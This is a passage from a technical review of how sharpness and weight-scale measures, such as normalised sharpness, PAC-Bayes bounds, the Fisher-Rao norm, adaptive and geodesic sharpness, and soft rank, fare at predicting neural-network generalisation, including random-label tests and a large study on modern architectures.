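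Conference reviewers of the paper by Neyshabur and colleagues raised some of these limits at the time. One called the analysis interesting but inconclusive. Another asked whether the measures could be used to compare different architectures, or solutions found by different algorithms. In a reply quoted by that reviewer, Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged that even a very simple variation in architecture was challenging to study with these measures.

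The paper finds "no clear choice yet" among the measures, but suggests that some combination of expected sharpness and norms captures much of how networks generalise. It gives no formula for the combination, a problem Tsuzuku and colleagues took up two years later. Cheng and colleagues kept the two quantities separate, as the bi-criteria plots do, but used ordinary datasets instead of random labels and varied the training settings and optimisers.

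## How have other measures of sharpness and scale fared on random labels?

Researchers have proposed several measures that combine sharpness and scale into a single number, and have tested most of them on networks that memorised random labels. Each measure tested was worse for the networks that generalised badly. However, the same was true of a norm that doesn't include sharpness and of sharpness without any adjustment for scale, so these results are weak evidence that the two must be combined.

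### Normalised sharpness

The measure that Tsuzuku and colleagues derived from the PAC-Bayes bound multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. In its full version, called normalised sharpness, each row and each column of a weight matrix has its own noise size. The weight in row i and column j receives noise with standard deviation σ_iσ′_j, and the matrix contributes the smallest possible value of

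Σ [H_ij(σ_iσ′_j)² + W_ij²/(σ_iσ′_j)²],

where W_ij is the weight, H_ij is the second derivative of the training loss with respect to it, and the sum covers all the weights in the matrix. The first term represents sharpness and the second represents scale. For a matrix with a single weight w and curvature H, the minimum is 2|w|√H, twice what the layer-by-layer version gives.

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a fully connected network and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and LeNet and a 16-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. They trained each of the four combinations 100 times, each time choosing a share of random labels from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They used Adam without regularisation or data augmentation so that the networks could fit even random labels. They measured the generalisation gap as training accuracy minus test accuracy.

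Normalised sharpness rose with the gap in all four cases. For the Wide ResNet, the correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.708 for a measure without the normalisation. The paper is unclear about what this second measure was, describing it in one place as the Hessian trace and in another as the trace together with the sum of the squared weights.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also used different losses for the two measures. For normalised sharpness, they divided each example's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss, but for the plain trace they used ordinary cross-entropy, whose curvature falls as the margins grow. The higher correlation could come from normalising the scores, from accounting for the size of the weights, or from both. Computing the plain trace with normalised scores would have separated the two effects.

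### An optimised PAC-Bayes bound

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, calculated a guaranteed upper bound on the test error. They trained fully connected networks on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Starting from the trained weights, they used gradient descent to lower the bound as far as they could by adjusting the average weights, the noise on each weight and the width of the prior.

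Their prior is a normal distribution centred on the random starting weights, with the same variance λ for every weight. If a weight has moved a distance Δ from its starting value and its noise has variance s, it adds

½[Δ²/λ + s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ)]

to the KL divergence. Scale enters through Δ, the distance moved. Sharpness enters through s, because a sharp solution tolerates little noise before the training error rises. A weight that has not moved and can take noise as wide as the prior adds nothing. If it can take only a hundredth of that variance, it adds about 1.8.

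The prior's single width comes from a list fixed in advance, so the bound is valid. For a network with one layer of 600 hidden units, the results were as follows:

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the trained network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error with noise | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error with noise | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the test error with noise | 16.1% | 135.2% |

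The bound is informative for true labels, at 16.1%, and useless for random ones, at 135.2%. The result for true labels is more impressive, because a valid bound for random labels could hardly have been below 50% when the network gets half of all new images wrong. The bound for random labels could still have been lower than 135.2%. With enough noise, the network would guess, the KL divergence would be near zero and the bound would be close to 50%. Dziugaite and Roy note that this would have been ideal, but their search did not reach it.

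The difference between the two bounds therefore depends partly on the search. The random-label network also trained for 120 passes through the data instead of 20, and the search for its bound took more, smaller steps. Dziugaite and Roy give only the total KL divergence, which was 39 times as large for the random-label network, so we can't tell whether it was larger because the weights had moved farther or because they tolerated less noise.

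### Margins divided by a norm

A measure can pass the test without any sharpness term. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divide each training margin by a measure of scale that they call spectral complexity. For a ReLU network, its basic form is

R = (s₁s₂…s_L) × [Σ(b_i/s_i)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

Here s_i is the spectral norm of layer i, and b_i is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors of the units in that layer. In a network without offsets, doubling one layer's weights doubles both R and the margins, so their ratio stays the same.

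"Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks" compares two versions of AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. Training used plain SGD with a step size of 0.01, without weight decay or batch normalisation. The two networks had similar raw margins, but the random-label network needed a larger spectral complexity, R, to reach them. After division by R and the size of the inputs, its margins were clearly smaller.

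Bartlett and colleagues also tracked the networks during training. The product of the spectral norms rose in step with the gap between training and test error, while the ordinary weight norm did not. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

The normalised margin is less convincing across datasets. By this measure, CIFAR-100 with its true labels looked as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100, but only a network trained on true labels learns anything that helps it classify new images. The normalised margin alone therefore can't show whether a network has learned or memorised.

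Rescaling single hidden units changes the product of spectral norms, as it does other products of layer norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues give an example with two hidden units in which the product of spectral norms rises from about 72 to about 4,300.

### The Fisher-Rao norm

*Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (Liang, Poggio and colleagues, 2017) proposed a measure that changes of this kind cannot affect, the Fisher-Rao norm. To compute it, one multiplies each weight by the derivative of an example's loss with respect to that weight and adds up the products. The norm is the root mean square of these sums across examples. It measures how quickly the loss on individual examples changes when all the weights grow in proportion.

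The norm combines scale and curvature, but only in one direction. If the labels are drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, the average squared sum equals the squared weight norm times the average curvature of the loss along the weight vector. For a ReLU network with L hidden layers and no offsets, Liang, Poggio and colleagues prove that

(Fisher-Rao norm)² = (L + 1)² × average of (Σ f_k ∂ℓ/∂f_k)²,

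where f_k is the score for label k and ℓ is the loss on an example. The weights appear only through the scores, so two networks that compute the same function have the same norm.

The norm's original definition gives the same value whether a network computes a layer as one whole or as two parallel halves. Tsuzuku and colleagues object that the value changes, but their formula squares each weight's product separately before adding, while the original definition adds first and then squares.

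Growing margins are a more serious problem. With two labels and the logistic loss, the term in brackets has size m/(1 + eᵐ) at a margin of m, which is 0.24 at a margin of 2 and 0.0005 at a margin of 10. Longer training can therefore lower the norm without changing the network's answers, just as it can lower sharpness.

For the test, Liang, Poggio and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and replaced each label with a random one with probability α. They varied α and the width, from 200 to 1,000 units per layer. The norm appeared to follow the generalisation gap as α rose, and with true labels it fell as the networks got wider, as the gap did. At the two extremes, the values were:

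| | True labels | Random labels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher-Rao norm, actual labels | 22.68 | 35.98 | 59% |
| Fisher-Rao norm, labels drawn from the network | 1.61 | 2.12 | 32% |
| Spectral norm | 136.67 | 205.56 | 50% |

The spectral norm, which does not measure curvature, separated the two networks nearly as well as the first version of the Fisher-Rao norm and better than the second.

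The values in the first row are also surprisingly high. For ten classes and the cross-entropy loss, the term in brackets can't exceed about 1.1 in size on an image the network classifies correctly. A network with two hidden layers that classifies every image correctly therefore has a norm of at most about 3.3, so the reported values must include images the networks got wrong. Either the networks had not fitted their training data, or Liang, Poggio and colleagues measured the norm on test images. In the second case, the norm would partly reflect the test performance it is meant to predict. This doubt does not apply to the second row, which doesn't use the true labels.

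### Curvature relative to the weight penalty

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compare curvature with the strength of weight decay. A penalty of ½λ‖w‖² on the weights corresponds to a normal prior with variance 1/λ. The Bayesian evidence for a model is the probability it gives to the training labels, averaged over all weights under this prior. Close to a minimum, its negative logarithm is approximately

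C + ½Σ ln(λ_i/λ),

where C is the total training loss plus the penalty, and the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of C. Scale enters twice, through the penalty in C and through the comparison of each curvature with λ.

If a change of units makes every weight ten times larger, the curvatures and the matching λ both fall by a factor of 100, so the ratios stay the same. This works only if λ changes with the weights, so rescaling the layers of a ReLU network while keeping the same penalty does change the result.

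To judge whether a model has learned anything, Smith and Le take its negative log evidence and subtract the loss from guessing, which is N ln n for N examples and n classes. A result below zero means that the evidence is higher for the model than for guessing. They tested this with logistic regression on 800 MNIST images of zeros and ones, for which the loss from guessing is 800 ln 2, or about 555. A direction with a curvature of 100λ adds ½ ln 100, or about 2.3, to the negative log evidence. If the model fits perfectly, the penalty is negligible and all other directions add nothing, about 240 of its 785 directions can have this curvature before the result reaches zero.

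With a weak penalty, the model could learn the true labels and also memorise random ones. For random labels, the result was above zero at every penalty strength. For true labels, it fell below zero at moderate strengths and was lowest at the same strength as the test loss. With a very weak penalty, it was far above zero even for true labels. The model still classified new images accurately, but its predictions were overconfident, so its test loss was high. The evidence therefore followed the test loss rather than the test error.

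Smith and Le could not calculate the evidence for deep networks, because the Hessian of a model with millions of weights is too large. Instead, they cite a 2017 finding by Krueger and colleagues that training deep networks on random labels raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue. That supports the link between memorising and sharpness, but it involves no comparison with scale.

### The volume of similar networks

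Another way to combine flatness and scale is to calculate how likely randomly chosen weights are to behave like the trained ones. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and move outwards in every direction until the network's predicted probabilities have changed by a set amount. The local volume is the probability that weights drawn from the prior fall inside this boundary. The prior is usually the normal distribution used to initialise the network.

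A flat solution has a wide region around it, and a solution with small weights lies where the prior density is high. Suppose a model has one weight, the prior is a standard normal distribution, and the weight can move by 0.1 either way. The local volume, which is the prior probability of that range, is about 0.08 if the weight is 0 and about 0.0009 if it is 3. The two solutions are equally flat, but their volumes differ by a factor of about 90.

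In a real network, Scherlis and Belrose measure the distance to the boundary in a sample of directions. Most random directions miss the few very flat ones that account for much of the volume, so they use the Adam optimiser's records to find directions that are likely to be flat, and sample those more heavily. This raises the estimates by a large factor, but it is still unclear how close they are to the true volume. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

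Scherlis and Belrose used a "poisoned" network instead of random labels. They trained two versions of a ConvNeXt image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and gave one an extra loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached a low loss on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalised worse. It also had the smaller volume, even when they measured its behaviour on ordinary training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable.

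For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. The order reversed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation images and the separate set of images also diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term slowed learning at first, and a network that has learned less usually has a larger volume. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing networks that fit the training data about equally well. The test involved a single pair of networks and didn't separate the effects of flatness and weight size.

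Wrong labels can also affect how sharply a network's outputs curve as its inputs change. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) trained small networks to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, with 30% of the labels wrong. This curvature rose late in training, but test performance did not improve. The result is only indirect evidence about sharpness, which concerns changes to the weights rather than the inputs.

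### What does passing the test prove?

Random labels make such a large difference to generalisation that very different measures can detect it. Normalised margins do so without including sharpness, as does the top eigenvalue in the study by Krueger and colleagues without including scale. Even the number of passes through the data would have identified Dziugaite and Roy's random-label network, which needed six times as many as the others. Detecting the effect of random labels therefore can't show whether sharpness, scale or the combination is the best explanation.

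A measure that passes the random-label test cannot necessarily rank networks trained on true labels. Dziugaite and Roy trained six such networks, with different widths and depths. Their generalisation gaps in error ranged from 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points, and their bounds from 16.1% to 22.3%. Of the 15 pairs, the bound orders three correctly and ten incorrectly, and the other two have equal gaps. The gaps are too similar for this to count heavily against the bound. But although the bound easily separated 2% test error from 50%, it did not help predict the smaller differences that usually interest researchers.

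Andriushchenko and colleagues object that new labels change the loss surface, but this objection applies to some measures more than others. The Hessian trace and normalised sharpness depend directly on the labels, so a difference in either could come from the labels as well as the weights. The spectral norm and the local volume don't use labels once training is over, so any difference in them must come from the weights.

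Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, point out that classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a whole class of models. They argue that no theorem does the same for a property of an individual model, such as a low norm, and that calling the property "simplicity" hides this gap. If they are right, a norm's success on the random-label test is a pattern in some experiments and may not hold elsewhere. Dziugaite and Roy's bound does follow from a theorem, but it applies only to the network with noise.

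The test is still useful as a minimum requirement. If a measure gives a memorising network the same value as one that has learned, or a better one, then the memorising network will meet any limit on the measure that the other network meets, so the measure can't guarantee good generalisation by itself. This rules out the raw margins and any measure that depends only on the architecture. One example is the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many different labellings an architecture can fit. Dziugaite and Roy give the same upper bound on it, 26 million, for true and random labels.

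The test is also easy to run, since it needs only two training runs and we know in advance which network should generalise worse. It is fairest when both runs use the same architecture, images and stopping rule. A researcher who claims only that a measure ranks networks trained on the same data could reasonably reject the requirement to pass this test, but would then need evidence from such networks.

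| Measure | How scale enters | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sharpness (Tsuzuku and colleagues) | Multiplies curvature by weight size | 0–100% random labels, Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Correlation with gap 0.911, against 0.708 without normalisation |
| Optimised PAC-Bayes bound (Dziugaite and Roy) | Distance from starting weights | True or random labels, two-class MNIST | 16.1% for true, 135.2% for random |
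| Normalised margin (Bartlett and colleagues) | Divides margins by spectral complexity; no sharpness | True or random labels, CIFAR-10 | Smaller margins for random labels |
| Fisher-Rao norm (Liang, Poggio and colleagues) | Multiplies squared weight norm by curvature along the weights | True or random labels, CIFAR-10 | 22.68 for true, 35.98 for random |
| Bayesian evidence (Smith and Le) | Weight penalty, and curvature relative to it | True or random labels, logistic regression on MNIST | Better than guessing only for true labels |
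| Local volume (Scherlis and Belrose) | Prior gives less probability to large weights | Normal or poisoned training, CIFAR-10 | Smaller for the poisoned network, but only late in training |

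## Does a sharpness measure that allows for scale predict generalisation?

A bi-criteria plot keeps sharpness and scale as two separate numbers. The alternative is to make the perturbation depend on the size of the weights, which gives a single number that stays the same after rescaling the network. Such measures predicted generalisation well in early tests on small image datasets, but much worse in a larger study that included modern architectures.

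### Adaptive sharpness

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) lets each weight move in proportion to its own magnitude. Its adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in training loss over all perturbations δ whose vector of relative changes, δᵢ/|wᵢ|, has length at most ρ. If ρ is 0.1, a weight of 20 can move by up to 2 and a weight of 0.2 by up to 0.02.

The two-weight model f(x) = abx shows why rescaling no longer matters. Relative changes of s and t turn the product ab into ab(1 + s)(1 + t). Since ab = 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the same relative changes have the same effect at both points. The adaptive Hessian trace, which multiplies each weight's curvature by the square of the weight, is also the same:

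| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature for a × a² | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Curvature for b × b² | 1 × 1 = 1 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |
| Adaptive Hessian trace | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive worst-case sharpness (ρ = 0.1) | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Kwon and colleagues prove this for any rescaling of the weights that leaves the loss unchanged.

They then compared adaptive and ordinary sharpness on networks that differed in batch size, step size, weight decay and dropout. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. One version limits the length of the whole perturbation, and the other limits the change to each weight separately.

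| Networks compared | Ordinary, limit on length | Adaptive, limit on length | Ordinary, limit per weight | Adaptive, limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.174 | 0.636 | 0.257 | 0.616 |
| Differing only in batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
| Differing only in step size | 0.563 | 0.577 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Differing only in weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Differing only in dropout | 0.102 | −0.092 | 0.161 | 0.225 |

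When networks differ in a single setting, adaptive sharpness improves on ordinary sharpness almost entirely when that setting is weight decay. Ordinary sharpness ranked networks well when only the batch size or step size differed, but it ranked them in the wrong direction when only weight decay differed. Granziol had found the same pattern. Adaptive sharpness allows for the smaller weights that weight decay produces, so in this test it corrected the kind of error that a difference in scale would cause.

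### Why the norm disappears from the bound

Adaptive sharpness is closely related to the PAC-Bayes combination of sharpness and norm. When the noise and the prior's width are both α times each weight's size, every non-zero weight adds the same amount to the KL divergence. The total is the number of weights divided by 2α², which is the same for every network with a given architecture, so only the sharpness term can rank those networks.

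The size of the weights still matters, but it now enters through the sharpness term, where wᵢ² multiplies the curvature. For a single weight with curvature H, the adaptive version is w²H and the normalised sharpness of Tsuzuku and colleagues is 2|w|√H, so the two rank networks in the same order.

A prior matched to the trained weights does not give a valid bound, but Kwon and colleagues prove a different bound that also depends on the norm of the weights. They add a small constant η to each weight's magnitude when setting the adaptive limits. Their bound is the highest loss within those limits plus a term that increases with ‖w‖²/(η²ρ²). They used η = 0.01 in training, which multiplies the squared norm by 10,000/ρ². Their training method therefore minimises adaptive sharpness and a penalty on the squared norm.

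### Relative flatness

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, measures one layer at a time. For a layer with a single unit, it is the squared length of the unit's incoming weights times the trace of the Hessian for those weights. With more units, it takes every pair of units, multiplies the dot product of their weight vectors by the trace of the matching block of the Hessian, and adds up the results. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper network. In the two-weight model, the relative flatness of the layer containing a is a²b², which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

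Relative flatness multiplies sharpness by the weights because increasing a layer's inputs by 10% has the same effect as increasing its weights by 10%. A network that tolerates proportional changes to its weights therefore tolerates small changes to the features it computes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) explains that Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into two parts. One depends on how well the training examples represent the rest of the data, and the other on how robust the network is to changes in its features. Relative flatness measures only the robustness, and it can predict the gap only if the training examples are representative and examples with similar features usually have the same label. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that Petzka and colleagues found a correlation between relative flatness and generalisation for a small convolutional network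 on CIFAR-10.

Measures that allow for scale can still disagree. The linear model with loss (w₁ + 2w₂ − 4)² has the same Hessian at every perfect fit, with curvatures of 2 and 8:

| Solution | Ordinary Hessian trace | Relative flatness | Adaptive Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 10 | 16 × 10 = 160 | 16 × 2 + 0 × 8 = 32 |
| (2, 1) | 10 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 4 × 2 + 1 × 8 = 16 |
| (0, 2) | 10 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 0 × 2 + 4 × 8 = 32 |

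Relative flatness favours (0, 2), which has the smallest norm, and the adaptive trace favours (2, 1). Which point generalises better depends on the data.

### The scale of the outputs

Adaptive sharpness does not change under rescalings that preserve the network's outputs, but it changes when the outputs grow. In the one-weight logistic classifier, for example, adaptive sharpness falls towards zero as the margin grows. Longer training can therefore make a classifier look flatter by this measure too.

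Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced logit normalisation, which removes this effect by dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation. (Logits are the network's scores before they are converted into probabilities.) For example, scores of 7, 4 and 1 have a standard deviation of about 2.45, so they become 2.86, 1.63 and 0.41. Doubling the final layer changes the scores to 14, 8 and 2 but also doubles their standard deviation, so the normalised scores stay the same.

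Training minimises the ordinary loss, so a trained network is not necessarily at a minimum of the normalised loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness for small perturbations depends mainly on the slope of the loss rather than its curvature. For random perturbations, the effect of the slope cancels out on average, so expected sharpness still measures curvature.

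### The test on modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether adaptive sharpness still predicts generalisation for the networks and datasets that practitioners use now. They distinguished the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation from the weak hypothesis that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too.

Their score is Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error, so a positive value means flatter networks tended to have lower test error. Replacing test error with the generalisation gap in error made little difference. In the main experiments, they measured sharpness on 2,048 training images or sentence pairs in batches of 256. They used a 20-step search for worst-case sharpness and 100 random perturbations per batch for average sharpness.

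They compared six collections of networks:

- 56 vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, trained on ImageNet. They differed in data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and the step size of a final round of training. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 54 vision transformers trained with the same settings on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.
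- 72 versions of CLIP, a model that had already learned from a very large set of images with captions. All but the original were fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.
- 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge how one sentence relates to another on a dataset called MNLI. Only the random seed differed.
- ResNets with 18 layers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained 200 and compared those with a training error of at most 1%.
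- Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, again 200 with the same limit on training error.

The table gives the range of τ over the perturbation sizes they tried, with a limit or noise level proportional to each weight:

| Networks | Worst-case, normalised | Worst-case, not normalised | Average, normalised | Average, not normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformers | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
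| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| CLIP | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| BERT | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets | −0.04 to 0.30 | −0.36 to 0.26 | −0.46 to 0.18 | −0.53 to −0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 transformers | −0.39 to −0.20 | −0.68 to −0.18 | −0.40 to −0.11 | −0.46 to −0.41 |

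Most values are close to zero or negative, and no version of the measure gives consistently positive values. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that their results support neither hypothesis.

The one clear exception is average sharpness with normalised scores on the transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch. Its τ was 0.46, which means that about 73% of pairs were in the right order. This version of sharpness is also the closest to the expected sharpness in a PAC-Bayes bound. But it had a negative τ for the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k. These generalised better than the ones trained from scratch, yet they were about as sharp or sharper by this measure.

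The BERT result is weaker evidence against sharpness than it looks, because all 50 models did about equally well on MNLI, which left little variation to predict. They differed much more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on superficial cues. In one part of HANS, error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but τ for worst-case sharpness was still between −0.24 and −0.09.

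### Why did the correlation fail?

In CIFAR-10 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that flatter ResNets tended to have lower test error when the networks compared had the same data augmentation and the same use of mixup, which trains on blends of two images. The correlation broke down across these groups. Some simple explanations for this can be ruled out, because the dataset is small, the ResNets are conventional convolutional networks, and all the networks compared had almost zero training error. For transformers, the correlation was not strongly positive even within a group.

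The results suggest that sharpness mainly reflects the step size used in training. Larger steps led to lower adaptive sharpness, especially within each group. When larger steps also improve generalisation, as they often do for ResNets trained from scratch, sharpness seems to predict it. In the CLIP experiments, larger steps damaged useful features the model already had, so the flatter versions did worse on unfamiliar kinds of images. For worst-case sharpness without normalisation at ρ = 0.002, τ was −0.51 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions, and −0.58 on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs.

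Allowing for the size of the weights did not improve predictions for the ResNets either. Ordinary worst-case sharpness with a limit per weight had a τ of 0.29 or 0.30 at every perturbation size. The adaptive version's τ ranged from −0.36 to 0.26 without normalisation, and normalising the scores raised its best value only to 0.30.

The large improvement that Kwon and colleagues found, which seems to contradict this result, came almost entirely from networks with different amounts of weight decay. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Andriushchenko and colleagues instead varied the step size, mixup, augmentation and the strength of sharpness-aware minimization. Correcting for weight size helps most when differences in weight size are what make ordinary sharpness a poor predictor. However, the ImageNet transformers did differ in weight decay, and worst-case adaptive sharpness still failed to rank them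 by generalisation.

The study tests a single number that combines sharpness with scale. It does not test whether the flatter of two networks with similar norms generalises better, so it leaves open whether two separate numbers would predict generalisation better than one. Cheng and colleagues later tested this by pairing adaptive sharpness with a second measure.

### Different definitions measure different norms

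Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to show what each definition measures. Such a network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_dx_d, where each coefficient βᵢ is the product of two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. It is in effect many copies of the two-weight model side by side.

If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled, the ordinary Hessian trace at a perfect fit is the sum of all the uᵢ² + vᵢ², and the top eigenvalue is the largest of these terms. Both change when u grows and v shrinks, even if the coefficients βᵢ stay the same. An adaptive measure depends only on the coefficients, but the choice of scaling determines how. Perturbing uᵢ in units of √|uᵢ/vᵢ| and vᵢ in units of √|vᵢ/uᵢ| makes average sharpness proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ| (the ℓ1 norm) and worst-case sharpness proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. Perturbing each weight in proportion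 to its own size replaces |βᵢ| with βᵢ² in both results.

Here are two invented sets of coefficients, one sparse and one evenly spread:

| What the measure depends on | β = (3, 0, 0, 0) | β = (1, 1, 1, 1) | Which looks flatter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute values (average sharpness, √ units) | 3 | 4 | Sparse |
| Largest absolute value (worst-case sharpness, √ units) | 3 | 1 | Spread |
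| Sum of the squares (average sharpness, proportional to weights) | 9 | 4 | Spread |

Rescaling u and v doesn't change any of the three measures. If only a few inputs matter, the ℓ1 norm is a good guide to generalisation. If all the inputs matter about equally, the largest coefficient is a better guide, so no single definition can be right for both kinds of data.

They trained 200 such networks on a task with 200 inputs, of which 90% were irrelevant. The adaptive trace that matches the ℓ1 norm had a τ of about 0.8 with the test loss, higher than that of the ordinary trace. But this adaptive trace could be inversely related to the adaptive top eigenvalue, so two reasonable definitions of sharpness can rank networks in opposite orders. Building scale into sharpness therefore requires choosing a norm, and the best choice depends on the data.

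### Symmetries in transformers

Da Silva and colleagues attribute the poor results for transformers to a mismatch between adaptive sharpness and the architecture. Transformers rely on attention, which lets each part of the input draw information from the others. Each unit of attention, called a head, multiplies several weight matrices together. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that a head computes the same thing if its value matrix is multiplied by the inverse of any invertible matrix g and its output matrix by g. The matrix g can mix the weights as well as rescale them.

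Adaptive sharpness is unaffected by rescaling but not by mixing. Consider a model that predicts (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, trained on the input 1 and the target 2 with half the squared error as its loss. Rotating both weight pairs by 45 degrees turns (1, 1) into (√2, 0) and leaves the prediction unchanged:

| | a = b = (1, 1) | a = b = (√2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction at x = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary Hessian trace | 4 | 4 |
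| Adaptive Hessian trace | 4 | 8 |

This change leaves the ordinary trace the same but doubles the adaptive trace. Scaling each weight's perturbation by the weight's magnitude accounts for parameter scale, but it makes the measure depend on individual magnitudes, which are arbitrary when weights can be mixed without changing the model's function.

Their solution, geodesic sharpness, treats all weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point. In the two-weight model, every pair (a, b) with the same product becomes one point. The method then finds the largest rise in loss within a given distance, measured between these merged points along the shortest curved paths (geodesics) instead of straight lines in weight space. These paths are hard to compute exactly, so the method approximates them. The simplest approximation gives the existing adaptive measures, but including further terms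 was crucial for recovering a correlation with generalisation.

Da Silva and colleagues tested this on diagonal networks with artificial data and on transformers for images and text. They report a strong correlation in both settings, and the one for large transformers was stronger than any they knew of. This is good evidence that symmetries hid a relationship that adaptive sharpness missed. But a measure is useful as a predictor only if its correlation also has the same sign from task to task. The correlation of −0.68 for transformers on CIFAR-10 is strong, but it means that flatter networks did worse. Removing every symmetry also doesn't settle which norm suits the data, since all the adaptive measures in the diagonal network were already invariant to rescaling.

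Parameter scale can still matter when a flatness measure removes the symmetries. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the Hessian trace on a space of merged points like the one da Silva and colleagues use. For networks that fit the data perfectly under the squared loss, Miyagawa proves that the output's average squared response to small changes in the training inputs is at most a constant times the trace times the squared spectral norm of the first layer. The constant depends on the inputs and on how one represents each merged point. Under further assumptions about how well the training data cover the input space, a small response implies good generalisation.

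The result includes the norm because it concerns changes to the inputs, whereas flatness concerns changes to the weights. A change in the input reaches the rest of the network through the first layer, so larger weights there amplify it. Miyagawa's experiment, on a ReLU network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, confirmed a separate theorem that solutions where SGD is stable have a trace of at most twice the batch size divided by the step size. It did not test whether flatness predicts generalisation.

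### Counting curved directions

In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) argue that the problem is how researchers summarise the Hessian. They use the soft rank, which is the sum of hᵢ/(hᵢ + λ) rather than of the eigenvalues hᵢ themselves, where λ is the strength of weight decay. An eigenvalue adds almost 1 to the soft rank if it is far above λ and almost 0 if it is far below. If λ = 0.01 and the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, the soft rank is about 2.5, and raising the largest eigenvalue to 10,000 would hardly change it.

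Rescaling changes the soft rank much less than it changes the Hessian's eigenvalues. In the two-weight model, the non-zero eigenvalue rises from 2 at (1, 1) to about 100 at (10, 0.1), but with λ = 0.01 the soft rank is close to 1 at both points. As λ goes to zero, the soft rank approaches the rank of the Hessian, which rescaling doesn't change. Shoham and colleagues also point out that weight decay breaks the symmetry. The two points have the same training loss but different penalties, so training with weight decay would not settle at the rescaled one.

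The soft rank also predicts the size of the generalisation gap. Under certain conditions, the expected gap in the loss approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. With a soft rank of 500 and 50,000 examples, the gap would be about 0.01. The main condition is that the network is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the images it labels "cat" with 80% confidence are cats. Its errors and confidence must also be unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs.

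Networks that fit their training data perfectly are often overconfident on new data. For overconfident networks, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by a factor that compares the network's errors with its predicted uncertainty. One can't estimate this factor from the training set, because an overfitted network makes almost no errors there but may make confident mistakes on new data. The prediction also applies to a fixed network as the number of examples grows, whereas modern networks often have more weights than examples. Shoham and colleagues report that the soft rank estimated the gap more robustly than the alternatives they tried, but the theory supports it best for networks that are not very overconfident.

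### Sharpness relative to the predictions

Ahmed and colleagues measure sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. The Hessian, H, measures the curvature of the loss, and the Fisher information matrix, G, measures how strongly the weights affect the network's predicted probabilities. Rescaling a weight changes its curvature and its Fisher value by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

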